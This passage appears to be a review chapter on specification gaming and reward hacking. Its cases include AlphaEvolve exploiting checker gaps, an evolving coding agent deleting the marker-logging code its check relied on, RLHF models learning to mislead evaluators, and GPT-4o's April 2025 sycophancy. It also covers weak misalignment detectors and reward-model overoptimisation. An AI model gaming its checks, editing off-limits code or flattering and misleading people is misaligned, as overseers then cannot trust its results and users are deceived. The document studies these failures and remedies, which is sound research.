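GenProg has the best-documented failure rate. Its developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects in real software. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked the repairs, or patches, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. For 37 of the 55 defects, no patch gave the right output even on the developers' own test inputs. The evaluation had accepted these patches because it used what Qi and colleagues call weak proxies, such as checking only that the program exited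 without reporting an error. For the other 18 defects, at least one patch passed the tests as intended, but only 2 of the 105 defects had a correct patch.

Of the 110 patches that passed the tests, 104 were equivalent to deleting part of the program's functionality, and some introduced security holes. Qi and colleagues then built a much simpler system, Kali, that could only remove functionality. It found correct patches for 3 defects and test-passing patches for 27, more than GenProg on both counts.

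GenProg produced no patches at all when rerun with corrected checks and extra tests that exposed the bad patches. Closing the loopholes stopped the gaming but did not produce repairs, unlike in the anecdotes in the collection. One likely reason is that few correct patches were among the changes GenProg could make. Another repair system's possible changes included correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but only 3 of those patches were possible for GenProg. The fitness function also gave little guidance, because most of the faulty programs failed only one test to begin with.

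This rate comes from one system on one set of 105 supposed defects, 36 of which were deliberate changes to the software, not bugs. GenProg's developers have since lowered their claims for it. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) write in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* that many of its design decisions mattered less than its role as "an existence proof" that a computer could generate useful patches.

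### When a language model writes the mutations

In newer systems a language model makes the changes instead of random mutation. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve gives the model a description of the problem and some of the better programs so far, and asks for improved versions. A separate program scores the results, and the highest-scoring ones go into later prompts. Unlike the random mutations in Sims's system, the model works from a written description of the goal, but selection still depends on the score.

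Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and reported a "cheating phenomenon" in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, for example, but a computer can check it only at a finite number of points. AlphaEvolve could exploit such gaps in the checking program instead of finding a real solution.

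Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. In one experiment, the system created a new kind of list and redefined what its length meant. Before each experiment, a second AI program checked the set-up for known loopholes and caught many common ones, but gaming was still common during the runs. One mathematician said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." Users usually ran a short experiment, looked at the results, tightened the scoring and started again, much as Krcah and Ofria had done.

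*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) documents two cases from a similar system, OpenEvolve. The task was to evolve a rule for which parts of a long text a language model should keep in its limited working memory. The scoring program didn't check that the number of items kept matched the memory budget, so a rule could score well by keeping too many. The researchers added the check, corrected the evolved programs and tested them again. Later, they found that a high-scoring program had changed code that was supposed to be off limits. The default prompt had not mentioned the markers that separate the editable code from the rest. They discarded the program and reported an earlier one.

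*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that if a program with an inflated score dominates the choice of parents, its trick spreads through the population and the rest of the search is wasted. In the paper's system, Vesper, a separate AI agent reads each program that passes the scoring, and any program it judges to be exploiting the test cannot become a parent.

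Another defence is to hide the scoring code. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that evolves by rewriting its own program. One task was to stop the agent from claiming to have used a software tool when it had not. The researchers' program inserted markers whenever the agent really used a tool, and treated a marker in the agent's own text as a sign of faking. One version of the agent scored highly after removing the code that logged the markers, which left the check with nothing to detect, although its instructions said not to change the markers. The researchers found that this kind of gaming was more common when the agent could see the scoring functions than when they were hidden. Another version, whose ancestors had first improved the logging of tool use, scored well without gaming.

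## A traffic controller rewarded for speed instead of travel time

In most of the cases so far, someone noticed odd behaviour and then worked out that the score did not match the goal. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) created such mismatches on purpose in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They chose simulators in which they could write the goal down as a true reward, then trained agents only on faulty versions of it. They could still calculate the true reward, so they measured how it changed as they made the agents more capable.

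### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues used four simulators. In one, the agent controls a few self-driving cars in motorway traffic among simulated human drivers. In another, it sets the level of lockdown for a population with COVID-19. In the third, it doses insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and in the fourth, it plays the Atari shooting game Riverraid.

For these they wrote nine proxy rewards, each wrong in one of three ways. A misweighted proxy includes the right quantities in the wrong proportions, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes. A proxy with what they call an ontological error uses a different quantity from the one that matters, such as average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with an error of scope measures too small an area, such as traffic speed only near the junction.

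The categories overlap. Pan and colleagues classed a pandemic proxy that left out the political cost of restrictions as a wrong concept, although leaving a term out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. In the version of the task used in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), the missing term has a weight of 10, the same as the term for infections. Agents trained without it keep severe restrictions in place even when few people are infected.

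The researchers varied the agent's capability by changing the size of its network, how finely it could choose its actions, how much noise they added to its observations, and how long they trained it.

### Holding cars on the ramp

In the motorway task, cars must merge into traffic from a ramp. The true reward is mainly the negative of the average commute time, so shorter journeys score higher. It also has smaller terms for harsh acceleration and for the gaps between cars. The proxy keeps those two terms, with the same weights, but replaces commute time with the average speed of all the vehicles.

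Average speed is a sensible proxy for travel time. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) ran the same simulator with a policy that imitates human drivers and confirmed that higher average speed went with shorter commutes, so a designer who had only watched people drive would have no reason to doubt the proxy.

When a car merges, the drivers behind it on the motorway brake to make room. Agents with small networks let their car merge. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. This blocked the cars behind it, so the motorway traffic no longer had to brake and average speed went up.

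The stopped cars count towards the average too, at a speed of zero, but the motorway cars outnumber them. Suppose there are 20 cars on a 2 km stretch of motorway and 4 on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, everyone slows to 30 km/h, and each journey takes 4 minutes. If the first ramp car stops, the motorway cars travel at 60 km/h and the average speed is

(20 × 60 + 4 × 0) / 24 = 50 km/h

so the proxy has risen by two thirds. The motorway drivers now finish in 2 minutes, while the ramp drivers wait. After an hour, the average journey so far is

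(20 × 2 + 4 × 60) / 24 ≈ 11.7 minutes

which is almost three times as long as with merging, and still growing. A stopped car lowers the average speed by the same amount however long it has been there, but it adds to the average journey every minute.

Holding cars back can shorten the average journey. In this example, the average would be shorter than with immediate merging if the ramp drivers could slip into a gap and finish within 14 minutes. Some real motorways use ramp signals to hold cars briefly. The proxy, however, does not measure whether a hold is short or permanent.

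Laidlaw and colleagues measured the damage on three of the four tasks. Their table compares a base policy, which imitates existing practice, with agents trained on either the proxy or the true reward. The numbers are true rewards, which are better closer to zero and comparable only within a row.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
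| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

In the traffic task, the agent trained on speed did about 25 times worse than the imitation of human driving. In the glucose task, the proxy emphasised the cost of insulin, while the true reward measured the patient's health. These figures are weak evidence of how often proxies go wrong, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose training settings that would make the agents exploit the proxy.

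### Sudden falls in true reward

For five of the nine proxies, Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those five, including the motorway case, true reward fell sharply once capability passed a threshold, because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. They called these shifts phase transitions, after abrupt physical changes such as water freezing.

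The change can be abrupt, perhaps because the car in the motorway task either merges or stays put, with little in between. Stopping the car was a high-scoring strategy for an agent of any size, but the small networks did not find it. The reward was therefore faulty from the start, and a trial with a small network would not have exposed the fault.

The researchers wrote the proxies to study misspecification, so four out of nine is not an estimate of how common phase transitions are. Something similar has since appeared in language models. In the coding environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), models began to exploit a flawed grader only above a certain size. But greater capability does not always make gaming worse. *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden test scores, though the gap never reached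 zero.

### What the proxy cannot show

A designer who watched only average speed would have seen the large networks as an improvement. Extrapolating from smaller networks would not have helped, because a sudden change in behaviour may not show up in earlier results. The easiest safeguard is to check a held-out measure, in this case commute times.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a current example, a language model that learned to answer questions by searching. It could earn points for searching a lot, citing sources and using the right format, whether or not its answer was correct. At one stage of training the reward was about 0.50, while the share of held-out questions it answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. The engineers doubled its maximum output length in case the limit was the cause, but the collapse recurred.

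*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that, in some settings, monitoring the training record cannot reliably reveal whether a model is being rewarded for wrong answers. The proof concerns models whose answers a program marks right or wrong. Suppose the program accepts a set of answers that could all be correct or could include some wrong ones. Training depends only on the program's marks, so the prompts, answers, rewards and updates are the same in both cases. A monitor that applies a fixed rule to this record will therefore reach the same verdict in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

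The proof assumes that nothing in the record shows which answers are correct. The motorway task is easier because anyone with a log of the cars' positions can calculate the journey times, though someone has to think of doing so.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect misaligned policies from their behaviour. Each detector compared an unknown policy with a trusted one, known to behave acceptably, using the probabilities that each policy gave to each action. A large difference was treated as a sign that the unknown policy was misaligned.

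The detectors performed poorly. The researchers scored each one by how often it would rank a misaligned policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task. A likely difficulty is that a policy can differ from the trusted one without being faulty, for example because it has found a better way to merge.

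### Repairs tested on the same tasks

Researchers still use these simulators to test remedies. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the evidence linking speed to commute time does not cover that situation. Their method subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward, and the penalty grows as the agent's mix of situations and actions moves away from the base policy's.

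In the theory, the penalty is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. This factor is 0.44 when r is 0.9 and 0.95 when r is 0.3, so a weaker proxy brings a larger penalty, which keeps the agent closer to the base policy's behaviour.

Comparing the policies' actions one step at a time, as developers usually do when training chatbots, was less effective. In the glucose task, an agent could give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, which looks harmless, and still take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Comparing the situations the policies reach detects this.

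With the penalty, true reward was higher than the base policy's in all three tasks, at −1.15 thousand in traffic, −11.17 in the pandemic and −47.6 thousand for glucose. But Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward. As Liu and colleagues point out, a designer without access to the true reward cannot choose the strength that way.

Liu and colleagues instead train the agent against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. In situations that the base policy never reaches, that reward can be arbitrarily low, which discourages the agent from going there. Their agents did better than agents trained with Laidlaw's method on these worst-case rewards and stayed competitive on the actual true reward. The designer still has to choose a correlation, and Liu and colleagues discuss how to do so without knowing the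 true one.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the faulty proxy reward and learn a correction to it. Their program shows a judge pairs of runs, one by the trained agent and one by a reference policy, and asks which is better. Where the judge disagrees with the proxy, the program mostly lowers the reward for the worse run and leaves the reward for the run the judge prefers alone. It then retrains the agent and repeats the process.

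This approach matched or beat every alternative they tried, and it does not require listing the exploits in advance. However, the judge in these experiments was a simulation based on the true reward, because asking experts would have cost too much. Training for longer on the corrected reward kept or improved performance in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually made it worse in the glucose task.

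### A cleaning robot with a rug

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) also creates a gap between proxy and goal on purpose, but in a world small enough to track every piece of dirt. A robot moves around a board of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one holding a bin. It can vacuum up dirt, carry one load at a time and empty it into the bin, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy is a simple sensor's count of the cells that do not look dirty, while the true reward is the number of loads delivered to the bin.

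The sensor's count rises when the robot covers a patch of dirt or picks it up, but not when it delivers the dirt to the bin. The robot can therefore exploit the sensor by covering dirt with the rug, or by picking dirt up and never delivering it. In a check with hand-written policies on 20 random layouts, a policy that only covered dirt averaged a sensor score of 24.0 and no deliveries, while one that cleaned as intended averaged 23.9 and 3.6 deliveries.

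Osei then trained an agent on the sensor score, with a potential-based bonus of the kind that Ng and colleagues proved safe. After 500 episodes it scored 23, but it had used the rug twice and delivered nothing. The board starts at 20, so a score of 23 implies that the robot dealt with three patches, and it presumably picked up the third and kept it. Osei, however, counts a gain of only two.

The fix uses constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises a reward while limiting a separate penalty. The penalty is 1 each time the robot covers dirt, plus 1 if it is still carrying a load when the episode ends. Osei subtracted twice this penalty from the training reward. The robot rarely completed the whole sequence of fetching and delivering by chance, so Osei recorded 20 episodes of genuine cleaning and drew half of each training batch from them.

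The repaired agent had the same sensor score of 23, never used the rug and delivered two of the four loads. It is hard to say how much of this came from the penalty, because the agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500 and learned from the demonstrations. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards zero.

Osei also claims a guarantee. Each patch that the robot deals with ends up covered, delivered or still in its hands, so over any episode

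gain in sensor score = deliveries + cost

If the cost can never exceed some limit K, the number of deliveries in every episode must be at least the gain minus K. Osei did not run a version with such a hard limit, and the penalty in the experiment only discourages the exploits. The repaired agent gained 3 with 2 deliveries and a cost of 1, and since it never used the rug, it must have ended the episode holding a load. Osei nevertheless writes that the repair eliminated this behaviour. Even a hard limit would not make a robot clean, because a robot that does nothing also stays within it.

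The equation also shows that anyone who can measure the cost can subtract it from the sensor gain to get the number of deliveries. The agent never receives the true reward directly, but the penalty supplies the information that the sensor was missing. In the motorway task, the equivalent would be a penalty for each minute that a car spends stopped on the ramp, though a designer would think of that only after seeing a car stopped there.

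The method's main limit is that the penalty covers only the two exploits Osei knew about. It is exact only because the little world allows no others. A real cleaning robot could push dirt under a sofa or block the sensor's view without being penalised under these rules. Laidlaw and colleagues make the same objection to constrained training in general, which they say "simply shifts the difficulty of designing a reward function" to choosing the constraints.

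## Chatbots and robots trained on human approval

Pan and colleagues could write down what they wanted from motorway traffic because the simulator recorded every journey. Nobody has a formula for a good answer or a graceful backflip, but most people can tell which of two attempts is better. Developers therefore often train systems on human judgements, and the results depend on what the judges notice.

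In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind used this approach to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. A person compared short video clips of its attempts. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

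Krakovna and colleagues list the hand as an example of specification gaming and attribute it to inaccurate human feedback. The two sorting questions again have different answers. The person's approval was a proxy for a successful grasp, but a second camera would have shown the failure at once.

### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the method. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each moment of behaviour a number that explains these choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals it gives to two clips, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

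e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the reward model predicts equal total reward for two options, each has a 50 per cent chance of being the one the person chooses. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 per cent. Chess ratings turn a difference in points into a chance of winning in the same way. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the person's choices as closely as possible. Meanwhile, the agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to earn as much predicted reward as it can.

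The reward model is meant to save human time. People judged less than 1 per cent of what the agents did. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a less elegant result.

The method relies on two proxies. The person's choice stands in for quality, and the reward model's prediction stands in for the person's choice. The hovering hand exploited the first, because the person misjudged the clips. Christiano and colleagues also found a failure of the second, in the video game Pong. A program that knew the game's score made the comparisons, so there was no human error. When it made all of them at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The reward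 model had captured only part of the goal. Comparing new clips throughout training gave much better results.

Chatbot developers use the same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Before RLHF begins, the language model learns to imitate examples of good replies, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. People then compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and the reward model learns from their choices. The reward model is usually a language model altered to produce a single score.

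### A model in place of the judges

Measuring how far a chatbot can safely optimise against a reward model takes more judgements of quality than researchers can afford to buy from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one it scored higher in each pair. Gao and colleagues used up to 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised language models against the proxies.

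They optimised in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers to a question and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. This needs no further training of the model. The second was reinforcement learning.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the starting one. This is zero if both give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the optimised model favours answers that the starting model would rarely write. For best-of-n it depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, d, and found that the gold score R followed two simple curves:

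R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. The constants depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it was trained on. A score of zero is the average score of the starting model's answers.

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.25. The best-of-n curve then gives these gold scores.

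| Answers compared (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from six, and choosing from 24 million is no better than taking the first answer. The proxy score would keep rising, roughly in proportion to d.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000. They then tested it for n up to 60,000, and it predicted the results well. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails when d is close to zero, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

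One question in the paper was what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 answers available, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55. Scores for single questions are much noisier than the averages in the curves, but the gold model still scored the pothole answer above the sponge, so it is a convenient but imperfect standard.

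Larger proxies were more reliable under optimisation, and so were proxies trained on more comparisons, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The size of the language model being optimised mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. In Pan and colleagues' simulators, more capable agents often gamed their rewards more. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, so their result is weak evidence that chatbots are different.

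The gold score probably falls because optimisation leads to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the proxy will score long answers highly even when the extra words add nothing. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better. They also show that if the proxy were the gold score plus ordinary independent noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall, so the proxy's errors must be more damaging than random noise.

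### Whether the pattern has persisted

Some developers now skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimise too. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to human-written ones. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

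Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. If the developer allows a KL divergence of up to K and has M comparisons, the best possible gain in quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The reasoning starts with drawing N answers at random and keeping the best. If quality follows a bell curve, the best answer beats the average by an amount that grows roughly as the square root of log N. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and they give no information about the rest. Once the optimiser is searching harder than the comparisons can guide it, it has nothing more to gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. K should therefore grow with log M.

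The researchers tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, training each proxy on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. The best gold score from up to 8,192 answers per question followed √log M closely, even after they added noise that changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain. Either way, more data improves the score slowly, since using 500 times as many comparisons raises √log M by only about 40 per cent.

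The same rise and fall appears when the reward comes from a language model that marks answers against a written list of criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions in this way, with OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps they had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark the trained model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

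The researchers argue that a judge that was merely too strict or too generous would shift the whole curve, not make it fall while the other rose. They concede that the stronger judge could make different errors as the trained model changes, so they also checked which criteria GPT-4o-mini was passing too easily. The results suggested that the model was using template-like shortcuts, such as writing answers that look well organised whatever they contain.

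Optimising against a proxy does not always reduce quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that adds the same amount to every true score ranks answers perfectly, so choosing by it does no harm. It also cites Khalaf and colleagues' analysis of best-of-n and similar methods, in which quality could rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to the answers it favours.

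### When approval rises and correctness does not

All these experiments use a model as the final judge. Gao and colleagues noted that their set-up could not capture mistakes by the human labellers, and gave the hovering hand as an example. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied such mistakes in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known right answers.

One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 words or word fragments, and to argue for the choice. The other was to write a program. The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model for each task. For the reading questions they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming they had too few human judgements to train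 a reward model, so they imitated their evaluators, who mostly ran a few simple tests. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

They then hired 35 people to check answers to the reading questions and 10 computing students to check programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program. Each group checked the model's answers to 250 questions, from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them. Checkers earned more money for correct decisions.

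| Task and reward | Approval | Evaluators' errors | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it measures how much more convincing the wrong answers became. The evaluators ended up doing worse than chance with the task-specific reward model.

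The models had learned to argue better for wrong answers. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and it made up more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the obvious mistakes people look for. In one example, its program passed all the evaluators' tests but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The program from before training passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but usually failed the evaluators' first test.

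Wen and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become careless. When the researchers rewarded the models for correct answers instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward was the cause. Evaluators with more time or skill might have done better, but Wen and colleagues did not test this.

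Unlike a boat circling in a lagoon, these failures misled the people who were supposed to notice them. The researchers warn that spot checks by developers might miss them too. They also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but not much better than guessing on their own model.

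### ChatGPT in April 2025

Sycophancy is the tendency of a chatbot to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In the best-known case, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

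OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed the model's memory of users and its training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In Pan and colleagues' terms, that makes the new reward a misweighted proxy.

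OpenAI had tested the update before release. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and no evaluation required for release measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the other results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

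The A/B tests were not a held-out measure because they counted, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that OpenAI had just added to the training reward. A model that had learned to please people would be expected to score well on both the reward and the tests. The testers' impressions were a more independent check on quality, but the company overruled them.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the problem from early use. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began a return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI first explained the problem in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which the blogger Willison (2025) linked to on 30 April. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes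 over time. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at that point. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the A/B results look good.

This account comes from the company, which did not publish the weights or the test results. It also said that the changes "may have played a part", so the thumbs signal is a likely but unproven cause.

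### Measurements of sycophancy in 2026

The problem extends beyond one update or one company. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models endorsed the harmful conduct users described, including deceit and lawbreaking, 47 per cent of the time, according to Stanford (2026), where some of the researchers work.

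Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict and repair it. Cheng (2026), summarising the study in *Science*, reports that it also made them more convinced they were right and more eager to keep using the chatbot. A company that trains on satisfaction or continued use, which are measures similar to clicks, would therefore reward the sycophancy that caused the harm.

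Other results depend heavily on how researchers test for sycophancy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a test by Laban and colleagues in which ten models changed 46 per cent of their answers when simply asked "are you sure?", but some of those changes may have been corrections. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) points out that measuring sycophancy requires knowing whether the user is right, because agreeing with a true claim is simply helpful. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* adds that scores change substantially when the user's view is phrased as a question instead of a statement, and that the AI judges that usually do the scoring have seldom been checked against people's own perception of sycophancy.

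Researchers have mostly blamed sycophancy on training with human preferences, since people often prefer replies that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. One benchmark measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, another how often it sides with the user's stated opinions, and the third how often it flatters people who ask for advice. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses after training on raw text, supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

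| Model | Gives up correct answer | Sides with opinion | Flatters in advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 65.9 / 53.4 / 48.0 | 71.4 / 91.8 / 91.8 | 41.2 / 76.6 / 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 | 78.4 / 60.5 / 63.8 | 71.6 / 79.6 / 81.8 | 52.9 / 83.9 / 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 | 59.0 / 50.9 / 45.1 | 72.1 / 84.8 / 92.0 | 47.5 / 74.5 / 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and three of the four were in OLMo 3. The biggest increases came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, when the models learned to imitate example replies. OLMo 3's score for siding with opinions also rose from 81.8 to 93.5 in a final training stage that used answers a program can check.

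Much of a chatbot's sycophancy may therefore come from imitation rather than from gaming an approval score. These results come from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose preference training used direct methods with no separate reward model. They do not show what happens when a company adds live users' ratings to the reward, as OpenAI did. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI said that its main reward signal had been restraining a tendency the model already had.

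### What the repairs leave unsolved

One fix is to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that an answer that exploits one model will score poorly on the others. Christiano and colleagues averaged three in most of their experiments. They also used disagreement between the models to decide which clips to show people, though this made the results worse on some tasks. Aouad and colleagues report that combining models can reduce overoptimisation, but according to the title of a 2023 paper they cite, by Eisenstein and colleagues, such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". This is probably because reward models trained on the same comparisons share some mistakes, which averaging cannot remove.

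Another repair penalises the chatbot for moving away from its starting model. Gao and colleagues tried this during reinforcement learning, with a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. At any given divergence, the chatbot then reached higher proxy scores but no better gold scores. The penalty only made training settle sooner, much like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

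Stopping training early works if the developer knows when to stop. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, the researchers removed a random 30 or 50 per cent of the marking criteria at each training step, so that the model could not rely on satisfying any one of them. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from the stronger judge still fell by 18.0 and 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when all the criteria were kept. All three versions had peaked at similar scores, around step 200. Stopping the ordinary run there would have given a better model than either modified run produced by step 600. But finding the peak requires the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much as the cheap one, and a developer who could afford to use it throughout would not need the cheap one.

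The formula from Aouad and colleagues gives some guidance without a second judge, because it relates the safe amount of optimisation to the number of comparisons. It gives the rate at which the limit should grow with the number of comparisons, but not the limit for a particular chatbot.

Correcting for a known weakness has had mixed results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a penalty on long answers did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

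Collecting new comparisons during training fixed the Pong agent. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should raise the final gold score by βd log k. Four rounds would add twice as much as two. They assumed that α and β stay the same between rounds, and did not run the experiment. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026), citing a 2025 study by Wolf and colleagues, says the problems with reward models persist when developers repeat the process.

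These repairs aim to make the reward model a better predictor of human choices, or to limit the damage when it is wrong. None would have helped with the hovering hand, because any reward model trained on those comparisons would have learned that hovering in front of the ball was good. The white lines worked because they changed what the judges could see. Wen and colleagues call for similar help for people who judge chatbots, for example from AI systems that criticise an answer or write extra tests for a program. They note that researchers have seldom tried these aids on subtle, misleading errors.

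## Coding agents judged by automated tests

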